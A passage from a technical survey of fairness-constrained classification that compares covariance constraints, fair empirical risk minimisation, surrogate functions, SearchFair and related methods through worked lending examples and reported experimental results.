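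The protected attribute S appears only in v, so training needs S for every case, but the finished model computes θᵀx from the other features alone. The method is therefore attribute-blind and loses accuracy as other blind rules do. An attribute with several values, such as race, needs a yes/no indicator and a pair of limits for each value. The longer 2019 version by Zafar and colleagues suggests a pair of limits for every combination of attributes to prevent fairness gerrymandering.

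### Covariance as a difference in mean scores

For two groups the covariance is the difference in mean scores in another unit. Let n₁ people have s = 1 and mean score m₁, and let n₀ people have s = 0 and mean score m₀. Then s̄ = n₁/n and 1 − s̄ = n₀/n, so

Cov(S, f) = (1/n) [(n₀/n) n₁m₁ − (n₁/n) n₀m₀] = (n₀n₁/n²) (m₁ − m₀).

Khatti and colleagues state this identity as a theorem and credit it to earlier work. The same ε is therefore a looser bound when the groups differ in size. The factor n₀n₁/n² is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.09 when one group makes up 10% of the data, so the permitted difference in means is almost three times as large for the unequal groups. In the Adult data, the race category "Other" contains 353 of the 45,222 people. A covariance bound of 0.01 would allow their mean log-odds to differ from everyone else's by 1.3, compared with 0.04 for two equal groups.

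As in the two-score example, groups can have equal mean scores but different selection rates. The converse also fails, although Zafar and colleagues assume that equal selection rates roughly guarantee equal means. For example, if the lender raised every applicant's log-odds by 3, it would approve everyone, which equalises the selection rates, but the covariance would not change.

### What the constraint does to the lender's scores

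Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression with a separate weight for each band. Without a constraint, the model reproduces the four repayment probabilities. The mean log-odds are 0.83 in group A and −0.61 in group B, so the covariance is a quarter of the difference, or 0.36.

With a binding constraint, the solution has a simple form. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to an applicant's score is the fitted probability minus the true one, η(x), and the derivative of the covariance is P(S = A | x) − P(S = A). Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

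fitted probability = η(x) − λ (P(S = A | x) − P(S = A)),

where λ is the multiplier of the covariance bound. This is the formula for the most accurate attribute-blind classifier. A model flexible enough to give every combination of features its own score therefore arrives at one of the optimal blind rules. A linear model with few parameters can only approximate it.

| Band | True probability | P(S = A \| x) − 1/2 | Fitted probability at ε = 0.05 |
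|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.43 |

Here λ is about 1.1. Band 3 rises just above one half, so the lender approves bands 1 to 3, with a gap of 0.30 and an error of 27.5%. Choosing ε is difficult. No decision changes until the bound falls below 0.07, a fifth of the original covariance. Zafar and colleagues concede that they know how covariance relates to selection rates only from experiments, since the relation depends on the classifier and the data. Khatti and colleagues found in their tests that a covariance bound could produce a required ratio of selection rates, but that the right bound was hard to predict.

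The constraint also fits support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between the two outcomes. Training a linear support vector machine is a quadratic problem with linear constraints, and the covariance bound adds two more linear constraints. A kernel machine draws a curved boundary by scoring people according to their similarity to the training cases. With outcomes coded +1 and −1, the score is f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ k(xⱼ, x). This is linear in the weights αⱼ, so the covariance is too.

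### Zafar and colleagues' experiments

Zafar and colleagues first tested the constraint on 4,000 synthetic examples with two features and equally common outcomes. They generated the protected attribute from a rotated copy of the features. A smaller rotation tied the attribute more closely to the outcome. Each table cell gives the accuracy of logistic regression, then the two groups' selection rates.

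| Link between S and Y | No constraint | Looser bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 87%; 33% and 74% | 82%; 44% and 62% | 74%; 50% and 51% |
| Stronger | 87%; 21% and 87% | 71%; 38% and 62% | 60%; 47% and 46% |

The constraint turned the boundary towards a direction in which the groups do not differ. With the stronger link, that direction held little information about the outcome, and the accuracy of 60% was not much better than tossing a coin. On similar data with the stronger link, a kernel machine's accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, even though a gap of eight points remained.

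The constraint reduced accuracy less on the two real datasets. In the Adult data, the protected attribute was sex. The other dataset covered 41,188 clients whom a bank had approached about a term deposit, and the protected attribute was whether a client was between 25 and 60 years old. Unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.6% on Adult, where it selected 8% of women and 26% of men. On the bank data, its accuracy was 91.1%, and it predicted a subscription for 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the others.

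They compared their method with three others, averaging over five random splits of each dataset:

- Preferential sampling, which duplicates or moves training cases near the boundary before training, did worst. In the 2017 tests its ratio of selection rates never reached 80%.
- The prejudice remover, the mutual-information penalty described earlier, was about as good as the covariance constraint. It was slightly worse on Adult and slightly better on the bank data, but it used S when making decisions.
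- Separate thresholds for each group gave the best trade-off, and also used S when making decisions.

To make the last comparison fairer, the 2019 paper also tested the covariance method with access to S. On Adult, it then reached 83.9% accuracy with a gap of 0.09, while group thresholds reached 84.0% with a gap of 0.07. The remaining difference is small, so most of the thresholds' original advantage probably came from using S.

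These accuracies look better than they are, because most people in both datasets have the unfavourable outcome. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has no gap between groups and is right for 75.2% of people in Adult and 88.7% of the bank's clients. On the bank data, a trained model improves on this by only 2.4 percentage points, so a fairness requirement could not lower accuracy by much more than that. To reach parity on Adult, the method moved men to the negative class and women to the positive class, but on the bank data it only changed positive predictions to negative ones for young and old clients. A bank looking for customers would not want this, which is one of the motives for the loss-budget form.

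### Fair empirical risk minimisation

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from equal opportunity and define fairness through the same kind of quantity that training minimises. For each group g, take the average loss among people with the favourable outcome:

R⁺_g(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | Y = 1, S = g].

A model is ε-fair if |R⁺_A(f) − R⁺_B(f)| ≤ ε. The meaning of this condition depends on the loss. If the loss counts mistakes, R⁺_g is the share of creditworthy applicants in group g whom the lender refuses, and the difference is the gap in true positive rates. Under this loss, the lender's most accurate rule is 0.27-fair.

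A constraint that counts mistakes is again a step function. The hinge loss of the support vector machine, max(0, 1 − yf) with outcomes coded +1 and −1, is convex, but the difference between two groups' hinge risks generally is not. Donini and colleagues therefore use the hinge loss in the objective and the linear loss (1 − yf)/2 in the constraint. For people with Y = 1 the linear loss is (1 − f)/2, so the difference between the groups' risks is half the difference between their mean scores.

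For a linear model with weights w, let u_A and u_B be the average feature vectors of the people with the favourable outcome in each group, and let u = u_A − u_B. Leaving the factor of one half to the choice of ε, the constraint is

|wᵀu| ≤ ε.

At ε = 0, the weights must be orthogonal to u, the difference between the two group averages. By the covariance identity, the vector v of Zafar and colleagues is also a difference between group averages, multiplied by n₀n₁/n². The two constraints therefore differ at ε = 0 only in that demographic parity averages over everyone, while equal opportunity averages over people with Y = 1.

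The linear constraint is a good substitute if the scores of people with the favourable outcome are, on average, close to the +1 or −1 decisions they produce. Donini and colleagues prove that the gap in true positive rates exceeds the linear difference by at most a term that measures this discrepancy, which was between 0.02 and 0.06 on their datasets. They also prove that the bound holds on new data, with an added error term that shrinks as the sample grows.

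### Building the constraint into the features

With ε = 0, the developer can impose the constraint before training starts. Pick a feature i for which uᵢ is large and solve wᵀu = 0 for its weight:

wᵢ = −Σ wⱼ uⱼ/uᵢ, summing over the other features j.

Substituting this into the score leaves a linear model in the new features

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ.

(The paper prints this last ratio upside down.) Suppose that, among people who repay, members of A earn $10,000 more on average than members of B and have held their jobs for two years longer. With income in thousands, the new feature is years in the job minus 0.2 times income, and its average is the same for repayers in both groups. Any linear model trained on features transformed this way meets the constraint, whatever its loss. The transformation removes one feature, so a lender whose only input is a numerical score has no features left.

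The transformation is easiest to interpret when the model may use S. The entry of u for S is 1, because S is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. Solving the constraint for the weight on S gives −Σ wⱼuⱼ, where the sum is over the other features. This weight acts as a fixed deduction from every score in A that cancels the average lead of A's repayers, which is equivalent to using a separate threshold for A.

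Kernel machines follow the same pattern. If the score is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), the constraint becomes

|Σᵢ αᵢ (average similarity of case i to A's repayers − average similarity of case i to B's repayers)| ≤ ε,

which is again linear in the weights. At ε = 0 the developer can instead remove the direction u from the kernel and run an ordinary support vector machine. Donini and colleagues also work out the dual problem, the equivalent form that kernel software usually solves, and find that the constraint adds a multiple of u to the weight vector. Zafar and colleagues leave this term out, because they take the ordinary dual and add the covariance bound to it. Their kernel version is therefore not exactly the bounded problem that they set out to solve.

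### Donini and colleagues' experiments

Donini and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0 on five datasets, after discarding others where an ordinary support vector machine had a gap of 0.1 or less. The table gives accuracy and the gap in true positive rates for linear models that may use S. The group thresholds follow Hardt and colleagues. The error-rate covariance is a variant by Zafar and colleagues that covers only misclassified people.

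| Data (protected attribute) | No constraint | Group thresholds | Error-rate covariance | Donini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (sex) | 79%, 0.14 | 74%, 0.07 | 71%, 0.03 | 79%, 0.04 |
| COMPAS (ethnicity) | 76%, 0.17 | 67%, 0.21 | 69%, 0.10 | 76%, 0.04 |
| Adult (sex) | 81%, 0.14 | 80%, 0.10 | 78%, 0.05 | 77%, 0.01 |
| German credit (foreign status) | 71%, 0.17 | 61%, 0.15 | 62%, 0.13 | 69%, 0.05 |
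| Heroin use (ethnicity) | 81%, 0.44 | 77%, 0.22 | 69%, 0.02 | 79%, 0.05 |

Their method removed most of the gap in every dataset and reduced accuracy by at most four points. When the models could not use S, the remaining gaps were about the same or larger, for instance 0.10 instead of 0.05 for heroin use. The transformed features also worked with the Lasso, a linear method that sets most weights to zero. On the arrhythmia data, the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and accuracy fell from 79% to 77%, while the model used about 8 features instead of 23.

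The rival methods' results are less convincing. Group thresholds are meant to equalise true positive rates, and with Adult's 32,561 training cases they should do so almost exactly, yet the table shows a gap of 0.10. On COMPAS they reportedly widened the gap. This suggests that the comparison used a poor version of that method.

A later comparison by Zafar and colleagues supports the suspicion. They ran all three methods, each with access to S, on COMPAS data for 5,287 black and white defendants and on records of 5,832 pedestrians whom New York police had stopped. On COMPAS, unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 66.4% and a gap of 0.29 in false negative rates, which equals the gap in true positive rates. The error-rate covariance constraint and group thresholds both reduced the gap to 0.01, with accuracies of 65.6% and 65.4% respectively. The method of Donini and colleagues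 left a gap of 0.09, with an accuracy of 64.9%. On the police data, all three methods had gaps of 0.04 or less and accuracies within one point of each other. Each paper's method did best in that paper's tests, and the differences in the second set are too small to show which method is best.

With the error-rate covariance, the solver may miss the best solution, a drawback that these results do not show. Who is misclassified depends on the parameters, so the constraint is no longer linear. It is a difference of convex functions, which the solver handles heuristically.

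### Covariance penalties with confidence intervals

The covariance approach is still in use, partly because a simple linear model allows statistical statements about its weights. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, turn the constraint into a squared penalty for any number of groups:

minimise R(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_g π_g² (mean score of group g − overall mean score)²,

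where π_g is the group's share of the population. Each term in the sum is the squared covariance between the score and membership of group g. The penalty is a convex quadratic function, so it keeps the training problem convex.

Shi and colleagues construct confidence intervals for the weights when data arrive as a stream and the algorithm processes each case only once. The algorithm estimates the covariance from the same stream that trains the model, so each case affects the current update and, through the running estimate, every later one. Standard formulas omit this second effect, and their intervals become too narrow when λ is large. Shi and colleagues derive the missing terms and show how to update them without storing past cases. In simulations with 10 features and up to 300,000 cases per stream, their 95% intervals contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time.

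On the Adult data, without sex as an input, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the selection-rate gap by 41%. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for logistic regression and 0.9 points for a smoothed support vector machine. Among the numerical features, the weight on hours worked per week fell the most, while the weight on education rose slightly.

Their other application is a linear regression that predicts hourly wages from American census data. The stated goal is equal average predictions, and the penalty acts on this directly because the score is the prediction. With λ = 4, the difference between men's and women's average predictions shrank by 66%, and the squared error rose by 2.75%. The reduction was almost the same in every period from 1980 to 2015, but the increase in error fell from 8.4% in 1980 to 1.25% in 2011–2015. A developer who keeps the same penalty weight for decades may therefore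 lose very different amounts of accuracy over time for nearly the same reduction.

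## When the smooth constraint is met but the decisions are still unequal

Suppose a lender scores four applicants in group A at 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B at −1, −1, −1 and 3. It approves everyone with a positive score, which means 75% of A and 25% of B. Yet the mean score is zero in both groups, so the covariance between score and group is zero and the scores satisfy the covariance constraint exactly.

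That constraint is one of many that replace the yes/no decision with a surrogate φ(f) and compare the groups' averages of φ(f) instead of their selection rates. The table shows four surrogates for the same eight applicants.

| Surrogate | Average in A | Average in B | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent line, min(0, f) | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
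| Steep sigmoid, σ(10f) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4999 |
| Actual decisions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bent line, from a second 2017 paper by Zafar and colleagues, is meant to follow the yes/no step more closely than a straight line does, but here it also misses the gap. The sigmoid detects about a quarter of the gap, and one ten times as steep detects nearly all of it.

### Why zero covariance guarantees so little

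Raising every score by the same amount changes the decisions but not the covariance, as with the lender's log-odds earlier. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the weights sᵢ − s̄ in the covariance add up to zero, so the model's intercept does not affect the constraint. If the lender adds 2 to all eight scores, it approves 75% of A and 100% of B, and if it adds 4, it approves everyone. A covariance of zero is therefore compatible with an approval gap of 0.50 in favour of A, a gap of 0.25 in favour of B, or no gap. Only the training loss determines the intercept, and that loss does not include selection rates.

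The lender with four bands has the same problem, even without hand-picked scores. With a covariance bound of zero, its logistic regression assigns repayment probabilities of 0.495, 0.565, 0.535 and 0.505 to bands 1 to 4. The lender refuses band 1 and approves everyone else, which gives the same reversed gap of 0.30 and error of 67.5% that a signed penalty produced earlier. If the bound is slightly looser, the lender approves band 1 and refuses band 4 instead, and the gap is 0.30 in favour of A. No covariance bound gives this lender equal selection rates unless bands 1 and 4 tie exactly.

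A flexible model can also equalise the groups' mean scores without changing any decision. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and group A's mean score is 0.5 higher. Lowering one refused member of A's score by 50 makes the means equal, and that person is still refused. A linear model can't easily single out one person like this, but a kernel machine can. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel machines on 1,000 people from the Adult data, varying the covariance bound and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. Tightening the bound reduced the selection-rate gap only in heavily regularised models and had no effect when regularisation was weak.

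They then required zero covariance on six datasets, without using S as an input. The table shows test results for four of them. The CelebA task is to predict from labels such as "Black Hair" whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph, and the Dutch census task is to predict whether someone has a high-income occupation. Sex is the protected attribute in both. The communities data concern violent crime in American communities, grouped by whether their share of white residents is above average.

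| Data and model | Gap, no constraint | Gap, covariance constraint | Difference in mean scores, covariance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Adult, linear | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adult, kernel | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dutch census, kernel | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Communities, linear | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Communities, kernel | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

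On Adult, the kernel machine nearly equalised the mean scores but kept almost all of the selection-rate gap. A linear model also failed on CelebA. The linear model for Adult closed the gap, but its 24% error is the same as predicting a low income for everybody would give.

These tests somewhat understate how well the covariance constraint can work. Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by accuracy alone, which favours flexible models. They also tried a procedure by Donini and colleagues, which shortlists settings with at least 90% of the best accuracy and picks the fairest. With it, the constrained models became about as fair as the best alternatives on most datasets, but still failed on CelebA with a linear model. Lohaus and colleagues object that this procedure makes it impossible to tell whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. That may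 not matter to a lender who only wants a fair model, but the lender can't rely on the procedure to produce one.

Lohaus and colleagues also point out that the error term in Donini and colleagues' guarantee is not convex, so it is hard to include in the training problem. The developer can calculate it only after training, when it is simpler to count the decisions.

### Bounds from above and below

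A linear surrogate can also show a gap when the true gap is 0. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives one small dataset where the surrogate gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.25, and another where the surrogate gap is 0.5 and the true gap is 0. In the second case, the constraint would exclude a fair classifier.

Their remedy uses two surrogates, one that never lies below the yes/no step and one that never lies above it. The selection-rate gap equals the approval rate in A plus the refusal rate in B, minus 1. Replacing both rates with averages of κ(f) = max(0, 1 + f) or of δ(f) = min(1, f) gives an upper and a lower estimate:

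U = average of κ(f) in A + average of κ(−f) in B − 1
V = average of δ(f) in A + average of δ(−f) in B − 1

The true gap always lies between V and U. An upper limit on U and a lower limit on V are both convex constraints, so the problem remains convex.

The trouble is that the two estimates are too far apart. For the eight applicants, V is −1 and U is 2, which says nothing about a gap that can only lie between −1 and 1. This is not bad luck. Since κ(f) is at least 1 + f and δ(f) is at most f, writing m_A and m_B for the mean scores gives

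U ≥ 1 + m_A − m_B and V ≤ m_A − m_B − 1, so U − V ≥ 2

for any scores whatever. If the lender requires U ≤ ε and V ≥ −ε, it needs ε to be at least 1, and a bound of 1 on the gap allows everything.

Zhang and colleagues set the limits on U and V by a more elaborate formula, but this still doesn't guarantee that a chosen tolerance will hold. On a synthetic dataset of 600 points, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier satisfied both limits for any tolerance up to 1.13. When they allowed no gap in one direction, the problem had no solution for tolerances up to 1.95 in the other. Zhang and colleagues report better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on real data, so their surrogates may still be useful in training.

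They also suggest a check that needs no surrogate. If the largest gap that any rule could produce from the available features is already below ε, the developer can train without a constraint. This works when the features define only a few categories, such as the lender's four bands. With many detailed features, nearly everyone in the training data is unique, so some rule can separate the groups almost completely.

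### Searching for the penalty weight

SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose, uses a surrogate only to steer the training and measures fairness by counting decisions. If the unconstrained model favours A, it minimises

R(f) + λ U(f) + β Ω(f),

where Ω(f) is the sum of the squared weights and β the strength of regularisation. The penalty is signed, so a large enough λ makes the model favour B. SearchFair trains one model with λ = 0 and one with λ = 1, checks that their true gaps have opposite signs, and then tries the midpoint. It keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes and repeats this ten times. A developer who accepts a gap of ε can stop as soon as the gap is that small.

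The search relies on a continuity theorem. The squared weights make the objective strongly convex, so each λ has a single best model, which changes continuously with λ. If only a negligible share of people have a score of exactly zero, the selection rates also change continuously. A gap that is positive at one end of the λ range and negative at the other must then be zero somewhere in between. This argument holds even if U approximates the gap poorly, and other convex penalties would also work.

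The condition on scores of zero matters because without it the search can return an unequal rule. If the four-band lender runs the search with the covariance as its penalty, bands 1 and 4 tie at λ = 4/3. The gap jumps there from 0.30 in favour of A to 0.30 in favour of B, and the search returns one of these two rules. With finely graded scores the jumps are much smaller, but on a finite sample they never vanish entirely.

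| Data and model | Gap, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, SearchFair | Error, same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.02 | 16% | 19% | 48% |
| Adult, linear | 0.00 | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| Adult, kernel | 0.01 | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Dutch census, kernel | 0.02 | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS, kernel | 0.07 | 32% | 40% | 46% |
| Communities, kernel | 0.02 | 14% | 32% | 34% |

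On CelebA, SearchFair nearly eliminated the gap in decisions but lost three points of accuracy. The difference in mean scores was still 0.42, so a tight covariance constraint would have excluded this model. On Adult, SearchFair predicted a low income for almost everyone, and on the communities data it did hardly better than a constant prediction. The theorem covers only the classifier's fairness, not its usefulness. On German credit data, with only 700 training cases, no method improved noticeably on the unconstrained model, whose gap was already about 0.05.

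Lohaus and colleagues also prove that a classifier that is both accurate and fair exists if, roughly, people resemble others with the same outcome more than those with a different outcome, by a margin that doesn't depend on their group. This is unlikely to hold when outcomes differ as much between groups as incomes do in the Adult dataset.

### Applicants far from the boundary

The other repairs change the surrogate itself. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, start from an identity:

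true gap − surrogate gap = average of (Ŷ − φ(f)) in A − average of (Ŷ − φ(f)) in B.

Each applicant contributes the difference between the decision (0 or 1) and the surrogate value. Under the linear surrogate, an approved applicant with a score of 20 contributes −19, which shifts the surrogate gap by 0.19 in a group of 100. Yao and colleagues looked for such applicants in the test data of logistic regressions, and classed 7.6% of people in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in the bank marketing data as unusually far from the decision boundary. Almost all of them had positive predictions, so their contributions do not cancel within a group.

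A sigmoid keeps each contribution below 1. Yao and colleagues use σ(wf), where w sets the steepness. In their tests with linear classifiers on the three datasets, the sigmoid left smaller selection-rate gaps than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs.

Bounded surrogates also allow a simple guarantee. Suppose φ takes values between 0 and 1 and equals one half at the threshold, and suppose every applicant's value lies within γ of 0 or 1, for some γ below one half. The decision is then the surrogate value rounded to the nearer end, so Ŷ and φ(f) differ by at most γ for each person. Each of the two averages in the identity therefore lies between −γ and γ, and their difference is at most 2γ. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, it follows that

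|true gap| ≤ ε + 2γ.

For the eight applicants and the ordinary sigmoid, ε is 0.12 and γ is 0.27, because σ(1) is 0.73. The guarantee allows a gap of up to ε + 2γ, or 0.66, and the true gap is 0.50. Khatti and colleagues print the bound as ε + γ, which is wrong because it gives 0.39, less than the true gap. Their proof doubles the surrogate and subtracts 1, which also doubles the distance from the end of the range to 2γ, but they leave it at γ. Yao and colleagues print an even smaller bound, ε/2 + γ, or 0.33.

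One can sharpen the correct bound by keeping track of signs. An approved applicant's surrogate value is never above the decision, and a refused applicant's is never below it. Only approvals in A and refusals in B can therefore hide a gap in A's favour. If p_A and p_B are the selection rates and g = p_A − p_B is the true gap, the hidden part is at most γ(p_A + 1 − p_B) = γ(1 + g). Solving g ≤ ε + γ(1 + g) for g gives

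g ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ),

and the same holds for a gap in favour of B. For the eight applicants this limit is 0.53, just above the true gap. With ε = γ = 0.05 it is 0.105, so the printed ε + γ is almost right when the surrogate is steep and badly wrong when it isn't.

In practice a few applicants will always be close to the threshold, where the surrogate value is near one half. Yao and colleagues extend the bound to cover them. For each such person, the surrogate differs from the actual decision by at most about one half, so together they add at most k_A/(2n_A) + k_B/(2n_B) to the ε + 2γ limit, where k_A and k_B are the numbers of borderline applicants in groups A and B, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. Ten borderline applicants add 5 percentage points to the limit in a group of 100, but only half a point in a group of 1,000. This is one reason Yao and colleagues recommend balancing the groups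 before training. In their tests, duplicating members of the smaller group or dropping members of the larger one made the results fairer, although accuracy sometimes fell.

They also conclude from this extension that dealing with people far from the boundary reduces the number of exceptions. This is wrong because, under a steep sigmoid, people far from the boundary have values very close to 0 or 1, and the exceptions are the people near it.

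A steeper sigmoid makes training harder, however. At a score of 1, the slope of the ordinary sigmoid is 0.20 and that of σ(10f) is 0.0005. For the eight applicants, the steep sigmoid measures the gap almost exactly but provides almost no gradient for reducing it. The slope is large near the threshold, so training can still move applicants across it if enough of them have scores close to it.

Yao and colleagues propose a second repair, which keeps the surrogate but multiplies its values in one group by a factor. After each round of training, they set the factor so that the surrogate gap equals the true gap, and train again. The repair improved the unbounded surrogates in their tests but sometimes made the sigmoids less fair. It cannot help with the linear surrogate for the eight applicants, because B's average score is zero and no factor changes that.

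### Hard constraints on a steep step

Khatti and colleagues combine a steep surrogate with a bound instead of a penalty. Besides the sigmoid, they use a smoothed step, whose input t is the model's output minus the cut-off. Before smoothing, the step is 0 up to t = −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.5, and stays at 1 after that. They round the two corners by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)) for a small μ, and make the step steeper by multiplying t by 50.

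Their constraint on the ratio of selection rates requires, for a ratio of 0.8, that the average surrogate value in each group be at least 0.8 times the average in the other. Without the factor of 50, the smoothed step came close to the required ratios, but the sigmoid fell far short. This is because their models output probabilities, so with a cut-off of one half, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and σ(t) lies between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two such averages can never be below about 0.61, even if the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. With the factor of 50, someone with a predicted probability of 0.6 gets a surrogate value of 0.993, and only people within about 0.06 of the cut-off have values more than 0.05 from both 0 and 1.

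The steeper surrogates tracked the decisions closely. With the smoothed step and a required ratio of 0.8, the constraint calculated from the surrogate differed from the one calculated from actual decisions by at most 0.0003 on both the Law School and the Adult data. The table shows the accuracy on the training data, and Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data.

| Requirement | Law School | Adult |
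|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates at least 0.8 | 90.1% | 81.4% |
| Ratio of selection rates at least 0.9 | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| Same prediction for everyone | 89.1% | 75.6% |

On Adult, the model still predicts much better than a constant prediction, unlike SearchFair's model. Some of the difference may come from the inputs, because Khatti and colleagues let the model use the protected attribute and Lohaus and colleagues did not. A ratio of 0.9 is also less strict than exact parity. The Law School result is less impressive, since nearly everyone in those data has the favourable outcome and the model is only about a point better than a constant prediction. In Khatti and colleagues' test with two fairness constraints on Adult, the model satisfied both by learning almost nothing, since its accuracy of 75.7% is practically that of predicting a low income for everyone.

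Khatti and colleagues solve these problems with sequential quadratic programming. At each step, the algorithm replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation and the constraints with linear ones, solves this simpler problem, and moves the weights towards its solution. The surrogate gap is a difference of two averages, so it can be estimated without bias from small batches if each batch contains a fixed number of people from each group. On a laptop, one training run of the Adult network, which has two hidden layers, took about 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. The problem is also no longer convex, so the algorithm may stop at a model that satisfies the constraint but is less accurate than another that also satisfies it.

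### When the surrogate objective has the right minimiser

The discussion so far concerns whether the surrogate gap matches the true gap. Song and colleagues (November 2026) ask instead whether minimising a surrogate objective leads to the optimal relaxed classifier. This classifier approves an applicant when η(x) − α − λ(a(x) − π) is positive, where α is the cut-off without a fairness requirement, a(x) = P(S = A | x) and π = P(S = A).

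Let L₁(t) and L₀(t) be the losses for giving a score t to someone who repays and to someone who defaults. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be the losses for the same score when one reads it as a guess about the group. Training minimises the average of L minus λ times the average of M. Song and colleagues assume that these losses are convex and that, for each applicant, the expected objective is strictly convex in the score and has a finite minimum. For demographic parity without S as an input, the minimiser then makes the optimal decisions if and only if three conditions hold for the slopes at a score of zero:

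L₁′(0) < L₀′(0)
L₁′(0) − L₀′(0) = M_A′(0) − M_B′(0)
α L₁′(0) + (1 − α) L₀′(0) = λ [π M_A′(0) + (1 − π) M_B′(0)]

The reason is short. When a function is strictly convex, its minimum lies at a positive score exactly when its slope at zero is negative. For an applicant with features x, the slope at zero is

η L₁′(0) + (1 − η) L₀′(0) − λ [a M_A′(0) + (1 − a) M_B′(0)].

The second and third conditions turn this into (L₁′(0) − L₀′(0)) · [η − α − λ(a − π)]. The first condition makes L₁′(0) − L₀′(0) negative, so the best score is positive whenever the optimal rule approves.

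Logistic loss with a covariance penalty passes the test. The slopes of L are −½ and ½, and those of M are π − 1 and π, so both differences are −1 and both sides of the third condition are zero. This is compatible with Lohaus and colleagues' result, which addresses a different question. The lender with zero covariance has an optimal rule in Song and colleagues' sense because their objective penalises the signed gap, so favouring B lowers the penalty. Consistency means that each λ gives the best rule for that λ. It doesn't establish which λ gives an acceptable gap, and the covariance is a poor guide to that.

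The second condition matters less than it appears to. If M_A′(0) − M_B′(0) were twice as large as required and the other conditions held, training with λ would give the optimal rule for 2λ. A developer who chooses λ by looking at the true gap would notice no difference.

Real training stops short of the exact minimum, so Song and colleagues also prove a calibration inequality:

ψ(excess of the true objective) ≤ excess of the surrogate objective.

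Each excess is the distance from the lowest value that any function could achieve, and ψ is a convex function that depends on the losses. It is invertible exactly when the pair of losses is consistent, and only then does driving the surrogate excess to zero do the same for the true one. For logistic loss with the covariance penalty and α = ½, ψ(u) is at least 2u², so

excess of the true objective ≤ √(½ · excess of the surrogate objective).

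The inequality guarantees a true objective within 0.01 of the best only if training brings the surrogate objective within 0.0002 of its minimum. A linear model with few features may never get that close, because the minimum is taken over all possible functions.

The theory also requires λ to stay below a limit, because the covariance penalty makes each applicant's fitted probability η(x) − λ(a(x) − π), which must lie between 0 and 1. For the four-band lender the limit is λ = 3, where band 1's fitted probability reaches 0 and band 4's reaches 1. Above the limit, training can lower the objective without bound by pushing scores towards infinity, so no minimiser exists. The limit can be very low if some applicants are almost certain to default and also likely to belong to A. In a simulation with a limit of 1.18, the true objective stayed close to its optimum below the limit and deteriorated steeply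 above it. A penalty on the absolute covariance would avoid the problem, because the objective could never fall below zero.

Song and colleagues applied the method to 150,000 consumer credit records from the public Give Me Some Credit dataset, 6.7% of which show a serious delinquency within two years. The protected attribute was being under 25, and the model did not use age as an input. They trained a support vector machine that weighted a missed default four times as heavily as a false alarm. Because they coded default as the positive class, equal opportunity required the model to detect the same share of defaulters in both age groups. That requirement protects creditworthy young applicants only indirectly, if at all.

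Without a fairness penalty, the detection rates differed by 0.127. At λ = 0.9 the gap was 0.0015, and the cost-weighted error fell slightly, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. At λ = 2 the gap was 0.489, because the stronger penalty raised young borrowers' scores past the point where the rates were equal. With logistic regression, the gap fell to 0.005 at λ = 0.4, again with little change in the error.

The small drop in overall performance is unsurprising, since only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25 and changing their predictions hardly affects the average. The gap of 0.0015 is more precise than the data allow. About 220 of the defaulters were under 25, so their detection rate has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. Song and colleagues also picked λ = 0.9 using the same predictions on which they measured the gap. The reduction from 0.127 is too large to be chance, but a lender using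 this model on new borrowers should expect a gap of a few percentage points in either direction.

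## Bounding the decisions themselves, and keeping the bound on new data

Training with a surrogate controls the model's scores, but its decisions may still differ by group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by measuring fairness on the decisions themselves. Its algorithm changes the penalty for each mistake in training and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to fit the model. It needs S during training but not when the model makes a decision.

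### The reductions approach

The first step is to write fairness as linear inequalities on conditional averages. For demographic parity, each group s has two:

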